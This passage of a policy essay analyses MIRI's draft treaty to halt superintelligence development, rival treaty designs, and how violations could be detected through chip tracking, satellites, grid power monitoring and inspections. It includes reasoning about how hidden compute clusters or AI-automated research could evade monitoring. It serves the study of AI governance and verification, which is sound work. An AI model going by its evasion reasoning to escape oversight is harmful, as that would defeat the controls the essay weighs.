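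In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI oppose such a moratorium. They argue that companies would build data centres abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, or put the money into better algorithms. Training a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 today, a nearly 600-fold drop that reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods. Existing sites such as Colossus 2 would also keep running. Leahy and Alfour say the United States would have weakened itself in the hope that China would do the same. They prefer international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

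The bill's export clause addresses part of this objection. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that Congress must pass to end the moratorium. It would also have to stop shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. An American company could still construct a building in the Emirates, but could not legally equip it with new Nvidia chips. It could buy from Huawei, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and has customers in China waiting for them.

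The clause does nothing about better algorithms, existing American data centres or chips already running abroad. It would also apply to allies. No country has the full set of required laws, so Nvidia would immediately lose almost its entire foreign market for AI chips. That market includes Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation the United States needs to keep advanced chips and machines out of China. Those governments might then see less reason to keep refusing Chinese customers.

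The test for comparable laws is also poorly suited to preventing superintelligence. A country could qualify by approving AI products before release and protecting workers and electricity customers, and still build as many data centres as it liked. If China halted every large training run on its territory, the Commerce Department might still have to refuse it chips because China had no law on union jobs.

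## What an international treaty would prohibit

A treaty could give the United States and China the mutual assurance that export controls and national bans don't provide, if both accepted the same limits and each could check that the other was complying. The most complete draft is the one Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. They describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

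### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system can do that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to determine how large a training run was.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
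| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to disclose its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. Officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even for runs large enough to be banned otherwise.

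The draft lets people keep using existing models but not improve them much. It sets this separate limit because many of these models are public and nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The limit on chips backs up the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The Colossus 2 data centre could reach 10²⁴ in about 15 minutes, so large sites need continuous monitoring. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. States would have 120 days to bring all their clusters under monitoring. That looks optimistic, since under the paper's timetable authorities would still be registering the smallest clusters in the second year.

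### Who decides

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A technical body proposes changes to the limits, and either country can veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes them just as hard to tighten.

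The draft also lets the United States and China block action against themselves. A state accused of cheating has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forcible measures. But no rule excludes an accused member from these decisions, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

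Other states can only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. They have no vote, even on amendments, which bind everyone as soon as the council agrees on them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was more democratic. Its council had the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and a simple majority could order an inspection. Smaller countries would probably prefer this version, but the United States and China are less likely to join a treaty that other states could tighten over their objections.

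A state can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it must surrender or disable its monitored chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such condition, and North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left in 2003. A small country that imports its chips might comply, but a superpower leaving to build superintelligence presumably would not. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each would then have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

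The paper sketches six stages that governments might follow. In the first, the United States and China would track their chips and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and in the fourth, the agreement would take effect. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. Arms control has often developed gradually, but companies could keep training larger models during the first three stages, which have no deadlines.

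### Why a fixed limit decays

Better algorithms and training data wear down any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, a system that needs C operations today will need C/rᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year. A system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

after five years, which is below the ban. Sixteen H100s could complete that run in about ten months. The developer would still be obliged to report it, but the cluster would be small enough to stay outside the monitored sites.

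The table shows how quickly the system would slip under each limit at other rates.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Time until it needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP (the ban) | Time until it needs less than 10²² FLOP (no approval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
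| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023 and leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model. Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

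The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself. In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examined how much computation developers needed to match earlier models on a set of benchmarks. The requirement fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. The paper's forecast for the coming year is a roughly 20-fold fall, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. A critic objected that the method is unreliable because it gives a twofold yearly fall at one level of ability and a nearly 30,000-fold fall at another. But the critic still expected that matching a leading Chinese model of September 2025 would take about a thirteenth of the computation a year later.

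These figures may overstate how fast a treaty's limits would decay. Developers can train a small model with little computation by using the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. A ban on large training runs would leave no new larger models to copy. Distillation could still spread the abilities of existing models, but it is a less promising way to reach a superintelligence that nobody has built.

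Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers have to test such an algorithm at many scales to learn how much it helps. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore make it harder to discover what works at 10²⁶. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the 2025 paper ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated from there to 10²³.

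### Restricting research

The council could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits every year. If it cut them to a third each year, the 16-chip limit would fall to about a fifteenth of an H100 within five years. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary home computer would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

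They therefore want to slow algorithmic progress, although they call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. An approach other than today's machine learning might need far less computation still.

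The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for spreading training across many small sites. It also restricts work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Officials would class each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but states could not fund, publish, teach or host prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

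The restriction would have to stop nearly all progress to achieve its purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. For a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to stay above the ban's threshold for 20 years, the computation it requires can fall by a factor of at most 1.26 a year, because 1.26²⁰ is about 100. If the restriction only slowed the yearly fall from tenfold to twofold, the ban would cover the system for less than seven years. Rules against publishing and funding would probably slow open research a great deal, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Secret work inside a state's own laboratories would be much harder to suppress.

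Article VIII of the earlier draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The later draft covers only advances that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. The narrower wording spares more harmless work, but researchers often cannot know how significant a method is before trying it.

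In the United States, a ban on publishing training algorithms might also violate the right to free speech. Since 1946 American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to stop it from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Until 1996 the government also controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, but later withdrew the opinion. A ban on training algorithms would raise the same question for a much larger field.

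### Rival designs

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), relies on a computation limit alone. It also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but bans possessing and using models above it as well as developing them. A company that trained such a model in 2026 could keep selling access to it under MIRI's draft, but would have to delete it under the 2023 treaty. Governments would also have to find every copy of the large models that people have already downloaded. Research on algorithms would stay legal. A yearly conference would review the limit, which home computers would eventually make hard to enforce. The treaty also provides for talks on an international agency that would itself study highly powerful AI and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

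Andrea Miotti later founded ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligence itself. The British bill that it drafted would also require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to overpower the authorities. If a treaty used that definition, a company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP as long as it took proper care to keep the model from becoming dangerous. MIRI's draft forbids that training run whatever precautions the company takes, but it would let a reckless project using 10²¹ FLOP begin without telling anyone. That project would be illegal from the start under ControlAI's approach.

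A definition based on what a system can do stays valid as algorithms improve, but inspectors cannot apply it until they have a model to test. They would still have to monitor chips and data centres, which gets harder over time. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, concedes that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become small enough to make monitoring impossible.

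Other proposals would let governments build the most advanced AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would put an international body in charge of computing power and models. To prevent that body from becoming tyrannical, states could shut down dangerous activity through collective off-switches.

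| Design | New training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Use of an existing model of that size | Research on better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Banned, apart from exemptions | Allowed at monitored sites | Restricted |
| 2023 compute cap | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| ControlAI's capability ban | Allowed with proper care | Allowed unless the model is dangerous | Allowed, except for automated AI research |
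| Joint project | Allowed only inside the project | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

A joint project weakens the motive to race because every member shares in the result. It also gives scientists powerful systems to study, which MIRI's draft largely denies them. But it could build the system that everyone fears. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence. A member could also steal the project's model and gain in a day what would otherwise have taken years. Scher and colleagues still list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so a joint project could follow the halt.

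### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial AI. How much that matters depends on what superintelligence could do. About 60 million people die each year. If a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 120 million more people would die over that period, equal to 1.5% of the world's 8 billion people. On this crude count, which ignores future generations, the halt is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence could have prevented every death, the halt would have to cut the risk by more than 15 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support the halt in the first case and oppose it in the second. Keeping existing models and exempting medical AI would reduce the loss of life.

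The research restrictions also require governments to monitor researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Monitoring so few people is feasible, and more than four million Americans already accept some monitoring in return for a security clearance, although they volunteered for it. The major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If training becomes cheap enough for small groups, governments will want to monitor far more than 5,000 people. Interviews by Chinese officials would also create opportunities for espionage, even with an American official in the room.

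The United States would give up more than China, because it is ahead. The agreement would not give China the best American models, and it would forbid China to train equally large ones. But the United States would lose most of the benefit of having more chips, since even Huawei's Horinger site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a few hours. The draft also allows members to sell each other AI chips by default, which would reverse the policy behind the export controls. If the agreement then collapsed, China would have more chips than if it had never joined. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need both countries' consent, so the United States could keep that advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Their worry is reasonable if a government can control what it builds, but a lead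 is worth much less if the winner would lose control of the system.

Governments could also abuse the controls. The draft treaty concentrates chips in a few places, tracks researchers, and gives an authoritarian state a permanent veto. It lets governments keep using existing AI for censorship and surveillance at home. It also has no expiry date, so either power could keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. But those people would have that power only if they could control the superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. The case for accepting the risk of abuse therefore rests mainly on the danger of extinction. A narrow mandate and public reporting would reduce the risk of abuse, but they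 would do little in a country without independent courts.

### Whether the limits still fit in late 2026

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the limits reflect uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous system needs. MIRI set the ban's threshold slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. The ban would prevent anyone from training a new frontier model by current methods, because the largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as much computation.

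The safety margin has shrunk, though. Developers can do more with 10²⁴ FLOP than they could 13 months ago, in November 2025. The gain is equivalent to having 3 times as much computation if efficiency improves threefold a year, 12 times if it improves tenfold and 26 times if it improves twentyfold. On Epoch AI's best guess, the ban's threshold would have to drop to about 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold for approval to about 10²¹, to be as strict as when MIRI proposed them. Sixteen H100s would reach the new approval threshold in 17 hours, which means that many more university laboratories would need permission for their experiments.

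A bigger problem is that AI systems now do AI research. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, running the existing models seemed unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The think tank IFP interprets the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies as a claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research.

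Scores have risen quickly on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an existing model by further training. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026. By August 2026, a system called Locus, running on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. With more computation, Locus trained models that together outperformed the official release of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that human engineers had refined.

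The draft's limits on computation would not affect such work. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, so refining it on a billion fragments takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the approval threshold. An AI system could run hundreds of these experiments without any one of them needing approval. The draft might still prohibit them as research, but interviews and employment records are of little use in enforcing that ban when an AI system does the research.

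Inspectors at monitored sites could try to check what the models there are being used for. This is much harder than spotting a large training run, because AI research looks like ordinary programming. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A small group could run a large open model on such a cluster and use it to develop better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight, but a trillion-parameter model would still fit on eight if it were compressed to half a byte per parameter.

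## How violations would be detected

A treaty's limits deter a violator only if it expects others to find its project before it finishes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives a target for inspectors that matches the first section's model without a reward. If G is the prize and S the penalty, their chance p of catching a builder has to satisfy

p > G/(G + S).

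If the penalty equals the prize, inspectors need a chance above 50%. If the prize is ten times the penalty, they need 91%.

A violator that builds a superintelligence may never be punished, since few governments would dare to impose sanctions on a state that controlled one. Finding the project a month earlier might change that, whereas doubling the threatened sanctions would not.

### Breakout time

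Assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of N chips then reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, in

10²⁴ ÷ (N × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹/N seconds.

Sixteen chips, the most that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand need about 12 days. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret cluster. The last two columns show their chance of finding it before it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and the penalty needed to deter a builder that values the prize at 100.

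| Unmonitored chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of discovery before 10²⁴ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 198 years | 70% | 42 |
| 100 | 116 days | 32 years | 18% | 460 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 2% | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 0.2% | 51,000 |

Large clusters are easier to find than small ones, so the table exaggerates the contrast. But even if inspectors had a 50% chance each month of finding the thousand-chip cluster, they would have less than a 25% chance of finding it in time. Their best opportunity comes earlier, during the months when the violator is buying chips and fitting out a building.

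A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty but would not produce a superintelligence with today's methods, and nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs. If it needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand chips would take more than three years. If better algorithms cut that requirement tenfold each year, a project that started two years later with the same number of chips would take 12 days.

Inspections also take time to arrange. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself and, if the council orders an inspection, another 24 hours to let inspectors in. Six days is half the breakout time of a thousand chips, and a site with 10,000 chips would finish long before inspectors arrived. Governments therefore can't wait for suspicious activity and have to find existing chips before anyone misuses them.

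Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline is roughly when a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter treaty could require destroying the chips and closing the factories. Scher and colleagues think a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

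### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, supervising known ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs get smaller.

The methods differ in what they demand of the country under inspection and in how soon governments could use them.

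| Method | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Low; reveals who buys what | Partial records exist |
| Satellite images | Low; needs no access | In use |
| Electricity records | Moderate; needs utilities' data | Utilities use similar methods against theft |
| Declared sites with resident inspectors | High | Possible as soon as states agree |
| Inspections of suspected sites | High | Precedent in chemical arms control |
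| Checks on what chips are doing | High; could expose models and code | Mostly needs years of development |
| Interviews with researchers | High for those interviewed | Possible now |
| Whistleblower schemes | Low | Possible now |
| National intelligence | High, and without consent | In use |

Sales records are a good starting point because few companies make AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread a training run over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who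 owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket.

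Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice if its owner hid it. Such a site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days to four months. Satellite images also do not establish what a visible data centre is for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it.

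*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect the site once it was running, but they could monitor the shipyards and the few ships able to lay power cables. Large clusters also need constant repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

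### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. A cluster this size with its own meter would stand out, because most businesses use far less power at night. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites that each used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

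A cluster inside a large factory or office building would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit to find it. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites in the United States that could hide 16 chips. A violator would need about 130 such sites to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace-safety regulator makes.

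Parshall does not consider smaller runs, but the same arithmetic applies to the draft treaty's limit. One site with 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. For a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the 235,000 candidates in that time, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable way to detect large projects spread over many sites, but a poor way to detect a single small cluster. All these figures assume inspectors never overlook a cluster in a building they visit.

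The method has had only limited testing. Parshall used recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus to show that the jump in power when a 16-chip cluster switches on would be five to seven times the usual background noise, even during the day. The test did not involve finding an actual hidden cluster, and Parshall could find no public data from the less accurate meters that utilities typically have where power lines leave a substation.

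The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and it assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. American officials could trust meters in their own country, but Chinese officials checking on the United States would have to rely on records from American utilities or install their own meters.

### Inspecting sites and checking chips

Once a government has declared its data centres, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and stay on site. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is a large-scale precedent, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material.

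The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites in each country per year, by teams that both the accuser and the accused approve. Twenty visits are enough to follow up good leads, but a random search would take thousands. Each government would therefore have to search its own territory, and its rival would have to check that the search was honest. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), no member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how well such inspections would work against a reluctant great power.

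Once inspectors have found the chips, they must also verify how they are used, because the same chips can serve customers or train a prohibited model. In the approach Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the owner keeps a register of everything the chips have done, inspectors check that it is accurate, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can account for 97% of them, the remaining 21,600 are enough for about 8 × 10²² FLOP. A violator would need 13 such months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unaccounted 3% would reach that total in four days, so the largest sites need far more exact accounts.

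Inspectors could check the register by rerunning a random sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also measure power use or copy the data passing between chips. A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections can make a large training run impractical while still letting customers use finished models.

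Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data moving between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance, but violators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features strong enough to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

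Parshall cites work from October 2026 by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, who found that fluctuations in a data centre's power use can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. This would help enforce a ban on training, but it would not reveal whether a finished model was being used to invent better algorithms. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise expects that checking only the total computation, or the share used for training, will not be enough.

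Scher and Thiergart nonetheless conclude that governments could probably verify many international agreements on AI, even very soon, if they had substantial political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. The vast majority of the methods they examine need years of research first, but physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI's draft depends on confirming that known data centres are not carrying out a large training run, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult. The draft's fallback, switching off any chips that inspectors cannot check, needs no new technology, but the owner would lose all the income from those chips.

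Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, are similarly hopeful about the long run. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little reassurance about small clusters.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report what cameras and meters miss, including a site's purpose and plans for sites that do not exist yet. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member reports it within the year is then 18% for a project with ten members, 64% with 50, and 98% with 200. Over a 12-day training run, however, the chance for a 50-member project is only 3%, so informants too are most useful while a project is preparing.

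Governments can make whistleblowing more likely by offering rewards and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests this program as a model, but Scher and colleagues left payments out of the draft treaty because a government might see them as bribing its citizens to betray it. The draft does promise asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since an engineer in a secret state project risks worse than dismissal.

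Interviews are harder to ignore than an invitation to report violations, but the people with the most to hide can lie. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even a weak sign of deception might help inspectors decide where to look next.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments for chips and recruit informants without the consent of the country they are watching. The IAEA has used their findings on Iran and North Korea. But agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources, and they make mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their agencies wrongly concluded that it had chemical and biological weapons. A false accusation about a secret AI project could make a rival abandon an agreement it had been keeping.

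### Checking a ban on research

A ban on AI research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

He therefore lists 28 mechanisms for raising confidence that a research ban is being followed. For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. For known AI companies, he prefers automated checks, in which trusted software reads the company's code and the work of its AI models and alerts a human only when it finds a possible violation. The software would have to resist attempts to fool it, and inspectors would need proof that the company had not hidden any code from it.

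Anyone who wanted to train a model at a monitored site would also have to submit the code, and reviewers would check it for methods that nobody had published or approved. A secret laboratory could still invent a better algorithm, but it could not use that algorithm to train models in the world's largest data centres.

Scher also expects the law itself to discourage most researchers, and guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability now falls tenfold a year, and progress slows in proportion to effort. At a tenth of the effort, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 10⁰·¹, or about 1.26, a year. A 20-year halt under the draft could tolerate about that rate. The estimate is speculative, as Scher says, and it assumes that researchers remain the bottleneck.

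AI systems that can do the research themselves would undermine that assumption. Until then, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips, and either may give it away, but afterwards it would need only chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, especially in that case. He is uncertain how easily governments could verify a research ban, and his doubts deserve some weight because he is also lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, which depends on such a ban.

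### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA plans its inspections around breakout time. It aims to detect the diversion of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb within about a month if the material is ready to use, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing. The corresponding goal for AI chips would be to detect a thousand unmonitored chips in less than 12 days.

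Nuclear inspectors have been good at accounting for material that states declare and much worse at finding what they hide. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that the IAEA visited regularly, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it wider access to information and to undeclared locations in countries that accept it. Undeclared chips pose the same problem, and a finished training run leaves less lasting evidence than enrichment does. Inspectors can find enrichment particles on a wall years later, but the training run leaves only files that its owner can move or delete.

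North Korea shows that detection alone may not stop a violator. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the following year, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had years to negotiate, threaten and offer aid, and still failed to prevent the test. If a country could develop dangerous AI within weeks of breaking an agreement, other governments would have to agree on their response in advance.

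### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has no routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

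In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it without access to the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

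The Soviet programme gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. If each of 10,000 employees had even a 0.1% chance of informing the West in a given year, somebody would almost certainly have done so in the first year. The programme stayed secret for well over a decade because its staff were isolated, closely watched and often unaware of its full purpose. A secret AI project in a closed state could use similar precautions and would need far fewer people.

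The Soviet side also had no verification to reassure it. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials apparently believed that it had secretly kept them. Inspections might have shown these officials that they were wrong and weakened the case for the Soviet programme.

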